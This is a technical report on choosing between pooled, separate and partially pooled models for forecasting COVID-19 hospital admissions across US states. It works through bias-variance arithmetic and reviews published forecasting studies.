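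A direct test would be to rerun past forecasts for every state using data on the contacts people actually had during the forecast window. If errors fell much more in Alabama and Mississippi than in Massachusetts, unexpected changes in behaviour would account for part of the gap. If errors fell by the same proportion in every state, behaviour would still matter for accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why some states are harder to forecast than others.

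## Choosing between one national model, separate regional models and partial pooling

If people in one state react sooner to rising admissions than people elsewhere, waves there will tend to peak sooner, and a forecasting model may need different parameters for that state. But a single state has little data to estimate them. A forecaster can use the same parameters for every state, estimate each state's parameters from its own data alone, or choose one of several compromises between the two.

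### Three versions of one model

Let $g_{s,t}$ be the growth of admissions in state $s$ in week $t$, measured as the change in their logarithm since the week before. A simple autoregressive model predicts next week's growth from this week's. The three options differ only in how they treat the coefficient $\phi$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Pooled:}\quad & g_{s,t+1} = \phi\, g_{s,t} + \varepsilon_{s,t+1} \\
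\text{Separate:}\quad & g_{s,t+1} = \phi_s\, g_{s,t} + \varepsilon_{s,t+1} \\
\text{Partly pooled:}\quad & g_{s,t+1} = \phi_s\, g_{s,t} + \varepsilon_{s,t+1}, \qquad \phi_s \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)
\end{aligned}$$

The coefficient measures how much of this week's growth carries over into next week, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of next week's growth that the model can't predict. In the partly pooled version, the states' coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. An extreme estimate from a state with little data is probably due to chance, so fitting moves it towards $\mu$. If $\tau^2$ is zero, every state has the same coefficient and the model is fully pooled. As $\tau^2$ grows, the estimates move less towards $\mu$ and the model approaches a separate fit for each state.

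Suppose a state's admissions rose from 100 to 120 this week. With a coefficient of 0.8, the model forecasts 139 for next week, and with 0.5 it forecasts 131. If the state's true value is 0.5, using 0.8 makes the forecast 6% too high after one week and 30% too high after four. The choice of coefficient matters mainly when admissions are rising or falling, because both coefficients give the same forecast when admissions are flat.

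Pooling states causes errors where recent growth carries over into future growth more strongly or more weakly than elsewhere. A state doesn't need its own coefficient just because its wave arrives late.

### Bias, variance and the best weight

The pooled coefficient is estimated from all the states' data, so chance has little effect on it, but it is biased for any state whose true coefficient is different. A separate estimate for each state avoids this bias, but with only a few weeks of data it can be far from the true value by chance.

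To compare separate fitting with pooling, let $v$ be the sampling variance of a state's own estimate, and let $d$ be the distance between the state's true coefficient and the common value. Assume the state's own estimate is right on average and the forecaster knows the common value almost exactly. The expected squared error of the coefficient is then $v$ with separate fitting and $d^2$ with pooling, so separate fitting has the smaller expected error when $d^2 > v$.

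Partial pooling takes a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the state's own estimate and $1-w$ on the common value. Its expected squared error is

$$w^2 v + (1-w)^2 d^2.$$

Across all states, the average of $d^2$ is $\tau^2$. Replacing $d^2$ with $\tau^2$ and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight with the lowest average error:

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}, \qquad \text{average squared error} = \frac{\tau^2 v}{\tau^2 + v}.$$

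This error is smaller than both $v$ and $\tau^2$, so partial pooling with the right weight beats both alternatives on average. The table shows two cases with $\tau^2 = 0.01$, so the states' true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.1. The last three rows are for an outlying state with $d = 0.3$.

| | Few data ($v = 0.04$) | Many data ($v = 0.0025$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the state's own estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
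| Average error, separate | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Average error, pooled | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average error, partly pooled | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Outlying state, separate | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Outlying state, pooled | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Outlying state, partly pooled | 0.059 | 0.005 |

With little data, pooling has a quarter of the average error of separate fitting, and partial pooling is only slightly better than pooling. With a lot of data, separate fitting has a lower average error than pooling. For this model, $v$ is roughly $(1-\phi^2)/T$ after $T$ weeks, so if $\phi = 0.8$, the two columns correspond to about 9 and 144 weeks of data.

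Hospitals have been required to report without interruption since November 2024, which gave forecasters about 100 weeks of data by October 2026. With that much data, the formula puts a weight of about 0.74 on a state's own estimate. This weight is a best case because it assumes that the coefficient stayed the same for two years and that the counts contain no noise.

Realistic models also have more parameters to estimate. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influenza model that ranked first in CDC's forecasting challenge for 2023–24. One component of the model is an autoregression with 24 coefficients, which uses eight weeks of history and an indicator of how close each week is to Christmas. When the team built it, hospital admissions data covered only one typical influenza season. Estimating 24 coefficients from one season in one state would probably have been infeasible,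 so they estimated a single set for all states.

A forecaster must also estimate $\tau^2$, and the raw spread of the separate estimates overstates it because sampling error adds to the true differences. In the first column, the separate estimates would have a variance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, five times the true variance between states. Subtracting the average sampling variance corrects this. Without this correction, the forecaster would use a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.2, and the average error would rise to 0.014, which is worse than full pooling.

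Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) derive a general version of the rule for linear models with several predictors in *Forecasting with panel data*. With many series, pooling is more accurate on average if ignoring the differences between them adds less error than estimating separate fits. Longer histories reduce the estimation error but not the error from ignoring real differences, so separate fits eventually do at least as well on average. This assumes that the relationships stay stable while the data accumulate, which is doubtful because the virus changes.

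### A state far from the average

In the example with few data, partial pooling has the lowest average error, but its error in the outlying state is higher than that of separate fitting (0.059 against 0.04). It beats separate fitting only in states where $d^2$ is below $v + 2\tau^2$, here a distance below about 0.24. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, only about one state in 70 is further out than this, so the average error gives almost no information about the error in the outlying state.

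*Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro, 2023) discusses a problem with partial pooling called the "tyranny of the majority". Standard methods aim for a low average error over all units, and some use the same weight for every unit. With equal weights, an unusual unit's estimate moves towards the mean by the same fraction as a typical unit's, which takes it a long way in the wrong direction.

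If the forecaster knew that $d$ was 0.3, the best weight on that state's own estimate would be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.69, and the error would fall to 0.028, lower than with any of the three methods in the table. But the forecaster has only the estimates. With $v = 0.04$, about nine states in 50 would have separate estimates at least 0.3 from the common value, but only about one state in 370 would truly be that far from it. Most states that look like outliers after nine weeks of data are therefore ordinary states whose estimates are far off by chance.

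Giacomini and colleagues propose weights that depend on each unit's own history instead of the spread across units. One version weights two forecasts by the inverse of their past squared errors. Suppose a state's own model has had an average squared error of 0.02 in recent weeks and the common forecast 0.06. The inverses are 50 and 16.7, so the state's own model gets a weight of 50/66.7 = 0.75. In a state where the common forecast has had the smaller error, it would get the larger weight. A short record makes these weights noisy too, but if a state has differed consistently from the others for several months, its own model would keep most of the weight.

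Pooling can lower the average error while making forecasts worse for many individual areas. Pesaran and colleagues forecast quarterly house price changes in 362 US metropolitan areas, estimating each model from the latest 60 quarters. Their pooled model had an average squared error 8% lower than separate models, but it beat the separate model in only 61% of the areas. Empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling that estimates the common distribution from the data, lowered the average squared error by 10% and beat the separate model in 94% of the areas. House prices follow steadier patterns than epidemics, so these percentages don't carry over to hospital admissions, but they do suggest that partial pooling can improve forecasts for most individual series as well as on average.

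The right choice also depends on who will use the forecasts. A national agency that must rank models across all states has good reason to minimise the average error. A state health department mainly needs accurate forecasts for its own state, so it should give more weight to evidence that its state is unusual.

### Why a flexible pooled model can match separate models

The pooled model described so far has one coefficient and cannot treat states differently. A more flexible model can use the same parameters for every state and still respond differently to different histories. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) prove that one shared function can reproduce any set of forecasts from separately fitted models. They call pooled models "global" and separate ones "local", but the terms do not refer to geography.

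We can prove this by treating separate fitting as a rule that takes a state's history, fits a model to it and produces a forecast. The same fitting method always produces the same forecast from the same history, so two states with identical histories can't have different forecasts. A single function can therefore match every history to its forecast, as a lookup table would.

A pooled model may need inputs that cover a longer period than separate models do. Suppose admissions have risen from 100 to 120 in each of two states. Waves have always peaked quickly in the first state, but have lasted for months in the second. Separate models that use only the latest two weeks of data can still give different forecasts, because their coefficients reflect each state's earlier waves. A pooled model with the same two inputs must give both states the same forecast. It can give them different forecasts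 if its inputs cover the past year or include a measure of how long earlier waves lasted.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but a forecaster still has to find it with limited data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore also compare how far each approach might overfit. For $K$ independent series with $N$ effective observations each, and errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected error on new data satisfies

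$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on the training data and $C$ is the number of different fits that the method can choose from. If a forecaster picks one of three models for each of 50 states, there are $3^{50}$ possible combinations. With 50 observations per state and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.11. If the forecaster picks one of three models for all the states together, it is 0.03. Even with a million candidates for the shared model, it would be only 0.06.

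A pooled model can therefore be much more complicated than any of the separate models and still be less likely to overfit, though it may not need to be so complicated. On 617 monthly economic and demographic series, a pooled linear model with 25 coefficients had lower errors than standard separate methods, one of which had about 1,600 parameters. The pooled linear model also did better on cumulative COVID-19 deaths in 56 regions in early 2020.

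These bounds describe worst cases and assume that the series are independent. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that strong dependence removes the guarantee, and states are far from independent when the same variant spreads through all of them within weeks. Fifty states in one national wave may provide little more information than a few independent epidemics. The comparison is also about the average over all series. For a single series, with the same set of candidate models, separate fitting has the better worst-case bound because it chooses the candidate that fits that series best.

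### Sharing some parameters and describing the states

A forecaster can share some parameters across states and let others vary. The autoregressive component of Flusion uses the same 24 coefficients for every state, but each state has its own variance for the unpredictable part of the series. Ray and colleagues let the variance differ because small states have much noisier data than large ones. Before fitting, they converted admissions to rates per 100,000 residents, took the fourth root to make quiet and busy periods more comparable, and adjusted each state's series for its own mean and typical high values.

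Each state may need its own error variance even when one set of coefficients suits them all. If forecast errors are about 5% in large states and 35% in small ones, a shared interval width will be too wide for the large states and too narrow for the small ones. An early component of Flusion pooled past forecast errors across places and data sources, and the team dropped it after one week because its intervals seemed too wide.

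Giving each state its own variance but not its own coefficients suits states whose epidemics develop alike but whose data differ in quality. One variance per state takes far less data to estimate than a full set of coefficients. This option won't help a state where growth really fades sooner than elsewhere.

Another option is to keep the model pooled but add facts about each state as inputs. Population is an obvious candidate because chance variation changes the best coefficient. Suppose weekly growth has a variance of $V = 0.04$ in two states, and a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, but one state admits about 1,600 patients a week and the other 16. With $n$ expected admissions, the best coefficient for the observed growth is approximately

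$$\frac{0.8V - 1/n}{V + 2/n}.$$

This gives a coefficient of 0.76 for the large state and −0.18 for the small one, even though the underlying epidemics behave identically. In the small state, an apparent rise often comes from one unusually high week, so the best forecast for the following week is a slight fall. A pooled model would have to use one coefficient for both states unless population is an input, in which case it can use different coefficients without a separate fit for each state.

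Flusion's main component worked this way. It used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, with 114 inputs, including population and an indicator for each place. In the fits for early January 2024, the trees used population more often than any other input except the week of the season. They made little use of the indicators for individual places, apart from the one for Puerto Rico, where influenza follows a substantially different pattern. Population therefore seems to account for much of the difference between states that the model could use. UMASS-gbqr, a gradient boosting model from the same university, is among the top individual models that Aygün and colleagues list for the COVID-19 Hub.

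The effect of adding an indicator for each state depends on the type of model. In a linear model, an indicator on its own only raises or lowers a state's forecasts. If the forecaster also multiplies it by every other input, each state gets its own coefficients. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that this is the same as fitting separate linear models, so all the sampling variance of separate models returns. Decision trees can split off one state where the data support it and treat the rest together.

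State features work well when the differences between states are related to something measurable, such as population, vaccination coverage or the share of a new variant. They can't help when a state differs for a reason that nobody has recorded. In that case, the state's own past forecast errors may be the only sign that the shared model doesn't fit.

### Groups of states and neighbouring places

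A forecaster can fit one model to each group of similar states instead of fitting 50 models or one. This works well if the groups are right. Suppose 20 states have a true coefficient of 0.9 and another 20 have 0.7, and each state's own estimate has a sampling variance of 0.04. If sampling errors are independent, a model for each group has an average squared error of 0.04/20 = 0.002. A single pooled model has an error of 0.011, mostly because its estimate averages 0.8, which is off by 0.1 in every state.

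If the forecaster groups the states by region, and each of two regions contains ten states of each kind, both regional models will have a coefficient near 0.8. Their average squared error is 0.012, slightly worse than that of one national model, because each regional model has the same bias but half the data. If the groups are correct except for one misplaced state, that state's coefficient is off by 0.2 and its squared error is 0.042, about the same as with a model of its own. The forecaster therefore needs evidence that states within a region behave alike before using regional models, and a shared border is only weak evidence of that.

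Methods from other fields can limit the damage. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) treats grouping as an optimisation problem in which each additional pool adds a penalty, based on the number of models and how unevenly the data are spread within a group. A series that fits no group can keep its own model. For US states, this might produce a few large groups and individual models for two or three unusual states with plenty of data.

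*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) groups the points in an electricity grid and uses one model per group, because demand differed too much between points for a single model but was volatile at each point. State hospital admissions present a similar problem, but with far fewer series. An electricity operator may have thousands to group, while dividing 50 states into ten groups leaves only five states in each.

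Fitting separate models to groups of series and adding features to a single model can improve accuracy by similar amounts. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested both on 100,000 series from many fields, recorded at intervals from an hour to a year. A single neural network had a scaled error of 0.815. Fitting a separate network for each recording interval reduced this to 0.763, and adding the interval and other features to a single network reduced it to 0.760. Features have an advantage for states that resemble one group in some ways and another group in others, because the forecaster doesn't have to choose between the groups.

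Partial pooling can also pull a place towards its neighbours instead of the national mean. Storlie, Rojas and colleagues (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Stochastic Spatiotemporal SIR Modeling*, describe a COVID-19 model that the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, used to plan for surges. It estimated a rate of spread for each of 3,109 US counties. Before seeing a county's own data, the model expects its baseline rate $\phi_i$ (here the logarithm of a transmission rate) to be

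$$\mu + \rho\,(\bar{\phi}_{\text{neighbours}} - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\bar{\phi}_{\text{neighbours}}$ is the average of the adjoining counties, and $\rho$ controls how closely neighbours resemble one another. If the overall mean is 0.1, the neighbours average 0.3 and $\rho$ is 0.9, the expected value is 0.28. With $\rho = 0$ the neighbours have no influence, and the county moves towards the overall mean.

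Partial pooling between neighbouring places suits a cluster that departs from the national pattern together. The estimate for a county with few cases can then draw on data from nearby counties in the same outbreak, whereas pooling towards the national mean would pull it in the wrong direction. The method is less suitable where behaviour or policy changes sharply at a state border, or where a city has closer links to distant cities than to the countryside around it.

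### Fine-tuning and combining forecasts

Fine-tuning starts from a shared model and continues training it on data from one state. Suppose the shared coefficient is 0.8, the estimate from the state's own data is 0.5, and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After two steps the coefficient is 0.743, equivalent to a weight of 0.19 on the state's own estimate. After 15 steps the weight is 0.79. The number of steps therefore works much like $w$ in partial pooling. A forecaster should stop early when the state has little data and can continue for longer when it has more.

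Fine-tuning a national model on one state's data is most useful for neural networks and other models with thousands of parameters, where it would be impractical to specify how each parameter varies between states. It also carries the greatest risk of overfitting, because a large network can memorise a state's past waves within a few rounds of training. To decide when to stop, the forecaster needs recent weeks of data from that state, which then can't be used for training.

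Researchers have also taken time series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on series from many fields, and fine-tuned them on epidemic data. According to *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), several groups report promising results for COVID-19 or influenza-like illness, but the role of these models in routine forecasting remains unclear. Success in adapting a general model to epidemics also doesn't show that it is worthwhile to adapt an epidemic model to a single state such as Ohio.

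A forecaster can combine the forecasts of a national model and a state model without changing either one. If this week's growth is 0.2, a national model with a coefficient of 0.8 forecasts growth of 0.16, and a state model with a coefficient of 0.5 forecasts 0.10. Giving the state model a weight of 0.2 yields 0.148, the same forecast as a single model with a coefficient of 0.74. For simple linear models at a one-week horizon, combining forecasts is therefore the same as partial pooling. Unlike partial pooling, it also works for models that have no parameters in common, such as a national neural network and a state health department's compartmental model, because the forecaster only needs to average their published quantiles at each level.

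Combining helps most when the two models are about equally accurate and make different errors. If one is much better, the best weight on the other is close to zero.

Pesaran and colleagues tested several weighting schemes in simulations. The most demanding case resembled many states at the start of a surge, with only 20 observations per series, large differences between series and current conditions far from the usual range. Compared with separate fitting, the average squared error was 5% higher with pooling, 12% lower with empirical Bayes and 21% lower with a combination that used series-specific weights based on noise and current conditions. When conditions were near the usual range in the same data, pooling instead reduced the error by 18%. A forecaster who chooses weights during quiet weeks may therefore choose badly for the next wave.

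### The cost of keeping many models running

The choice depends on the weekly work of running the models as well as on their accuracy. Pooling replaces one model per series with a single model, as *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) notes, but risks missing patterns found only in a few series. A Hub team with separate models has to fit and check 52 of them before each Wednesday's deadline. For simple regressions, finding out why one state's coefficients suddenly changed and deciding whether to trust them usually takes more time than running the models.

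If one state submits a faulty count, its separate model may produce strange forecasts for weeks. The same fault has little effect on a pooled model's coefficients, which are estimated from all 50 states, but a programming error or a badly chosen input in a pooled model affects every state at once. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) suggests that shared parameters may also make forecasts more stable. This matters because hospital planners will lose confidence in forecasts that change sharply each week when the data have barely changed.

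Partial pooling takes more upkeep than one national model but less than separate regional models. The forecaster maintains one program but has to check both the common distribution and the individual states. Fine-tuning requires storing and updating a version of the model for each state. Combining national and regional forecasts takes the most work if one team runs both models, and very little if other teams already publish the forecasts. A team of two or three people would usually do better with one well-tested pooled model and a few state features than with 52 models it doesn't have time to inspect.

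### A new variant that no state has seen

The calculations so far assume that past and future data come from the same process, but a new variant can change the true coefficient in every state at once. If the coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1.1, pooled, separate and partly pooled models all start with an additional error of about 0.3. Longer histories don't reduce this error and make it harder to notice, because the old data give a very precise estimate of a value that no longer applies.

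A pooled model can recover faster than a separate one. After four weeks of the new variant, a separate model has four observations. By the rough formula for $v$, with the original coefficient of 0.8, its estimate has a variance of 0.36/4 = 0.09. A pooled model has 200 observations from 50 states. If they were independent, its sampling variance would be 0.0018, and adding the variance between states of 0.01 gives an average error of about 0.012. Because the states share one national wave, their data might be only as informative as data from ten independent states. The average error would then be 0.019, still about a fifth of the separate model's.

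Pooling helps most when a new variant reaches states at different times. For states it reaches late, a pooled model can use coefficients that already reflect growth in the earlier states, while a separate model needs local data first. But during the changeover, a single coefficient averages states where the new variant dominates with states where it has barely arrived. Adding the variant's share in each state as an input would let the model distinguish between them.

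Pooling helps only if the forecaster also gives old data less weight. ARGO, which fits each state separately, discounts older data so heavily that it relies on the equivalent of about nine equally weighted days per state. This lets it adapt quickly, but its coefficients would be very unstable without the penalty that shrinks them towards zero. Partial pooling could instead shrink them towards the values in other states, which seems better when the same variant is spreading everywhere.

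Storlie and colleagues let the rate of spread in each county vary from day to day, but tie it to the rates on nearby days and in nearby counties. This is partial pooling over time as well as space. A sudden change in many counties at once can shift the estimates quickly, while a change on one day in one county looks more like noise.

Before the new variant has reached any state, a model can only learn from earlier variants or related diseases, which pooling also allows. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a pooled model of a pandemic can learn from outbreaks in other decades or of other pathogens. Flusion's training data combined one typical season of influenza admissions with two other measures of influenza that had longer records. For COVID-19, training on the Alpha, Delta and Omicron waves in every state gives a model data on three changes of variant. The period since November 2024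 may include no change as abrupt as Omicron, so a model trained only on that period will probably produce intervals that are too narrow when the next such change comes.

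## What tests of shared and local models have found

The most direct test of pooling is to fit the same model once to all states together and once to each state alone, then score both versions on the same forecasts. Nobody seems to have published such a test for COVID-19 admissions in US states. Some shared models have forecast state admissions well, and hospitals have found some local models useful, but researchers compared these models with other kinds of model. A shared model's good score may therefore come from the sharing, better inputs, a better type of model or a favourable test.

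The nearest equivalent test is of Flusion, an influenza forecasting model. Ray and colleagues trained its gradient boosting component on all locations together. When they later retrained that component on one location at a time, its forecasts became less accurate. They concluded that Flusion did well mainly because this component learned from many locations and several measures of influenza at once.

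The influenza result probably overstates what pooling would add for COVID-19 now, because the team had only one typical season of hospital data. COVID-19 forecasters have about two years of data, and many use much simpler models. The advantage Montero-Manso and Hyndman found for pooling in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths has the same limitation, because they used short records from early 2020.

### Separate fits to short local records

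Results from Pennsylvania show how badly separate models can do when each has only a few weeks of data. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital one week ahead in 60 counties. They fitted each statistical model to one county at a time, using that county's latest eight weeks of data. The table gives the average percentage error for each third of the counties, grouped by their usual number of patients.

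| Forecast | Fewest patients | Middle third | Most patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 23.8 | 22.7 | 17.9 |
| Autoregression on the last value | 32.4 | 26.9 | 20.1 |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 26.5 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
| Autoregression with three more inputs | 35.7 | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| The same, with inputs predicted by a language model | 31.2 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| Language model given the last eight values | 25.4 | 22.6 | 19.6 |

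Makkuni and Joshi did not include a pooled model, but two of the rows come close to a comparison of shared and separate parameters. The autoregression forecasts next week's number in county $c$ as

$$\hat{y}_{c,t+1} = a_c + b_c\,y_{c,t},$$

with $a_c$ and $b_c$ estimated separately for each county. Repeating the last value is the same rule with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ everywhere. Estimating the two numbers locally raised the error by 36% in the counties with the fewest patients, 19% in the middle third and 13% in the counties with the most. The bias–variance rule predicts this pattern, since eight weeks of small, noisy counts say little about the right values of $a$ and $b$.

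However, the target favoured the simple rule because each weekly value was a 14-day average. Consecutive values shared seven days of data, so next week's number could not be very far from this week's. Weekly admissions have no such overlap. A common $b$ estimated from all 60 counties might also have done better than either version.

Adding inputs made the local models worse. Makkuni and Joshi gave the autoregression the number of intensive care beds, ventilator use and Google searches for loss of smell or taste, so it had five parameters to estimate from at most seven week-to-week changes. When they replaced the observed inputs with a language model's predictions of next week's values, the error fell slightly below that of the plain autoregression. In all three groups of counties, it was still higher than the error from repeating the last value.

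The language model that forecast directly from a county's last eight values is also a shared model, because it has the same parameters for every county. It did better than the local autoregression in all three groups, with the largest improvement in the group with the fewest patients. But each prompt named the county, and the waves were several years old, so the model may have used information about those waves from its training. Nearly all the forecasts, from both shared and local models, changed direction about a week after the actual numbers did.

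Data from Virginia show the opposite risk, that a shared parameter is wrong for one place. The model in *A multi-method approach to modeling COVID-19 disease dynamics in the United States* estimates transmission over time separately for each county but uses one set of disease parameters for the whole state. To test this assumption, the researchers also estimated the parameters separately for Richmond, Norfolk and Montgomery County, then used both the statewide and local parameters to forecast cases and deaths from 1 to 28 November 2020.

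The state had recorded 223,568 cases and 3,973 deaths, or 1.8 deaths per 100 cases. At that ratio, Montgomery County's 3,884 cases would have meant 69 deaths, but the county had recorded 15. A count of that size typically varies by about four through chance, so the county's ratio really was lower, perhaps because the people infected there were younger. A local estimate based on 15 deaths is imprecise, with a standard error of about 26%, but it is much closer to the truth than the state ratio, which is more than four times too high for the county.

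In Richmond, the state ratio gives 117 deaths, compared with 82 recorded, which is a much smaller discrepancy. A forecaster who pooled all three places would therefore do fairly well in Richmond and badly in Montgomery County. Three places over four weeks are too few to show which approach is better in general, and the experiment covered cases and deaths, not admissions.

### One neural network for every state

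Wang and colleagues fitted their neural network to all 50 states and Washington DC with a single set of parameters. They converted counts into rates per resident before training so that the most populous states would not dominate it. One branch of the network takes the latest 7 days of data and another takes the latest 28. For every weekly forecast date, they retrained the network on the preceding 15 months of data. Each forecast was the median of 15 predictions from networks trained with different starting values and horizons.

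Each week they left the three places with the lowest, median and highest admission rates out of the training data, and stopped training when forecasts for those places no longer improved. The network therefore made forecasts for a few places whose data had not been used directly to fit its parameters. Comparing its accuracy there with its accuracy elsewhere would be a useful measure of how well parameters fitted to some states work for others.

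The only local information in the network is what it receives as input: a state's own recent cases and admissions, and Social Proximity to Hospitalizations, the measure of admissions in socially connected states. For state $i$ on day $t$ this measure is

$$SPH_{i,t} = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,h_{j,t}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{F_{ij}/U_j}{\sum_k F_{ik}/U_k},$$

where $h_{j,t}$ is the number of admissions per 10,000 people in state $j$, $F_{ij}$ is the number of Facebook friendships between the two states, and $U_j$ is the number of Facebook users in state $j$. The weights stay fixed while the admission rates change daily.

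Dividing by $U_j$ gives small states more weight than their share of friendships would. Suppose people in one state have on average 30 friends in a large state with 30 million users and 3 friends in a small state with 1 million users. The weights are proportional to 30/30 and 3/1, so they are 0.25 for the large state and 0.75 for the small one. If the large state has 4 admissions per 10,000 people and the small one has 1, the measure is 1.75. Weighting by friendships alone would give 3.7. The formula may therefore understate the risk from a wave in a large state with many links to the state being forecast.

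The researchers trained the network with and without this input and compared the results on ten weekly forecast dates in the Omicron wave, from 6 December 2021 to 7 February 2022. The errors below are daily averages over the 28 days of each forecast.

| Forecast | Error in admissions per state | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Network with admissions in connected states | 65.70 | 26.7 |
| Network without them | 78.67 | 32.6 |
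| Network with admissions and cases in connected states | 127.25 | 51.8 |
| Hub 28-day ensemble | 108.08 | 41.3 |
| Hub trained ensemble | 133.34 | 47.4 |
| Hub baseline | 132.28 | 61.0 |

Adding admissions data from connected states reduced the error by 16%. The data made no difference on the first day of the forecast, but by day 28 the error was about 23 admissions lower, as one would expect if waves take time to travel between states. The 15 predictions behind each forecast were also closer together in nine of the ten weeks. These results are good evidence that data from other states can improve a forecast. They don't show whether states should share parameters, because states shared them in all three versions of the network.

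Without information from connected states, the shared network's error was still 27% lower than the ensemble's. That information therefore accounts for only about 30% of the full model's advantage over the ensemble. The rest could come from pooling, the network's design or the test conditions.

Adding cases in connected states nearly doubled the full model's error, bringing it almost level with the Hub baseline's. This version did about as well as the others, or slightly better, until late December, then failed around the turning point in early January. By then, home testing and Omicron had changed the number of reported cases per admission. The network had learned the older relationship from 15 months of data, and because every state used the same parameters, the mistake affected forecasts nationwide.

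The full model also had a better (lower) weighted interval score than the 28-day ensemble, at 45.18 against 71.26 in the Omicron wave and 29.26 against 32.96 in the Delta wave. About 70% of its advantage during Omicron came from lower penalties for overprediction (10.3 against 28.8), and most of the rest came from narrower intervals. The two had almost the same penalty for underprediction. The full model thus did better mostly because it did not keep forecasting high admissions after the peak. The ensemble had the lower average error on two dates in mid-December, while admissions were climbing.

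The network's intervals were also more reliable despite being narrower. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, while the ensemble's contained 69%.

The forecasts made on 3 January 2022 are the most relevant to states with diverging trends, because the Omicron wave had peaked in some states but not in others. The network predicted the shift from rising to falling admissions, but overestimated the peaks. Its errors were lower than the ensembles' in states with low, medium and high admission rates, and its errors for day 23 had less of a geographical pattern. One set of parameters can apparently forecast admissions in states at different stages of a wave. However, this result comes from a single forecast date, and separate networks might have done the same.

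Two features of the test favoured the network. Wang and colleagues scored all the forecasts against a seven-day average of admissions, but the Hub's teams were forecasting raw daily counts. If a state averages 100 admissions a day and reports 80 on Sundays, a team that correctly forecasts 80 for Sunday has an error of 20 against the average. The Hub had also warned that its ensemble was unreliable beyond 14 days. The smoothing could explain a good part of the network's lead in the Delta wave, which was only 6 admissions per state per day, but it less easily explains the lead of 42 in the Omicron wave.

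ARGO, which fits a separate model to each state, also had a lower average error than the ensemble in 2021, so beating the ensemble isn't evidence for pooling. ARGO and the pooled model forecast different targets over different periods, so comparing their margins over the ensemble can't show which approach is better.

### A pooled autoregression and its hybrids

One of the strongest individual models in the current Hub is a much simpler shared model, UMass-ar6_pooled. Its team's description, which Aygün and colleagues quote, amounts to the following rule for admissions $y$ in state $s$ and week $t$, leaving out any constant term:

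$$y_{s,t+1}^{1/4} = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \phi_j\, y_{s,t+1-j}^{1/4} + \varepsilon_{s,t+1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{s,t+1}) = \sigma_s^2.$$

The forecast depends on data from the last six weeks. All locations share the six coefficients $\phi_1$ to $\phi_6$, but each has its own error variance $\sigma_s^2$. Fitting 52 jurisdictions separately would require 312 coefficients instead of six.

Taking the fourth root of admissions lets large and small states share coefficients without the large ones dominating the fit. Suppose one state is expected to have 16 admissions a week and another 1,296, and forecasts miss because of both chance and a 10% error in growth. In raw counts, the typical errors are about 4 and 135 admissions. After the fourth root, they are about 0.13 and 0.16. A square root would leave the large state with much bigger errors than the small one, and a logarithm would do the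 reverse.

Aygün and colleagues gave ERA, their system for writing forecasting programs, short descriptions of eight Hub models, including this one, and ERA wrote its own version of each. The researchers then had a language model analyse pairs of these versions and told ERA to combine their strengths, which produced 26 hybrids. Eleven hybrids had a lower WIS than both of the models they combined, and ten beat the Hub ensemble.

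The pooled autoregression and CMU-climate_baseline, which forecasts from what is usual for the time of year, were the most common parents of the successful hybrids. One hybrid combined the autoregression with CEPH-Rtrend_covid, an epidemiological model that estimates how many people each case infects. Aygün and colleagues suggest that this combination worked because it stayed consistent with how diseases spread but still adjusted quickly to recent data.

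This is only weak evidence in favour of pooled autoregressions. Each of the eight parent models would appear in two or three of the ten winning hybrids on average, so a model needs only a few more appearances to be among the most common. The scores cover 624 combinations of date, horizon and place, but only three consecutive forecast dates (5, 12 and 19 April 2025). The researchers chose the winners from dozens of programs, so some probably won by luck in those weeks. None of the hybrids used a version of the autoregression with separate coefficients for each state.

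In the longer test, which covered the whole 2024–25 season, ERA had a WIS of 26 and the ensemble had 29. For each forecast period, ERA chose a program based on how well the program had performed over the preceding six weeks. The programs used only past admissions and state populations. ERA also had the lower WIS in most states, so its average lead didn't depend on a few large states.

Part of that lead may come from working in hindsight. Six of ERA's versions of the eight Hub models beat the teams' own submissions, although ERA's versions followed the same descriptions. Possible reasons include better programming and ERA's access to revised data. In both tests the researchers compared finished programs, so the results can't separate the effect of sharing parameters from the effects of other differences in the code.

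### PandemicLLM and the case for regional models

The suggestion that some regions need their own models comes partly from the results of PandemicLLM, a shared model. Du and colleagues adapted LLaMA2, a general language model from Meta, to data from all 50 states. For each state and week, the model receives about 300 words of text describing how the state ranks on population and health care, how it voted in the 2020 presidential election, its current policies and vaccination rates, and the variants in circulation. A small neural network adds a numerical summary of recent hospitalisations. This approach is an example of pooling with state features, as described in the previous section.

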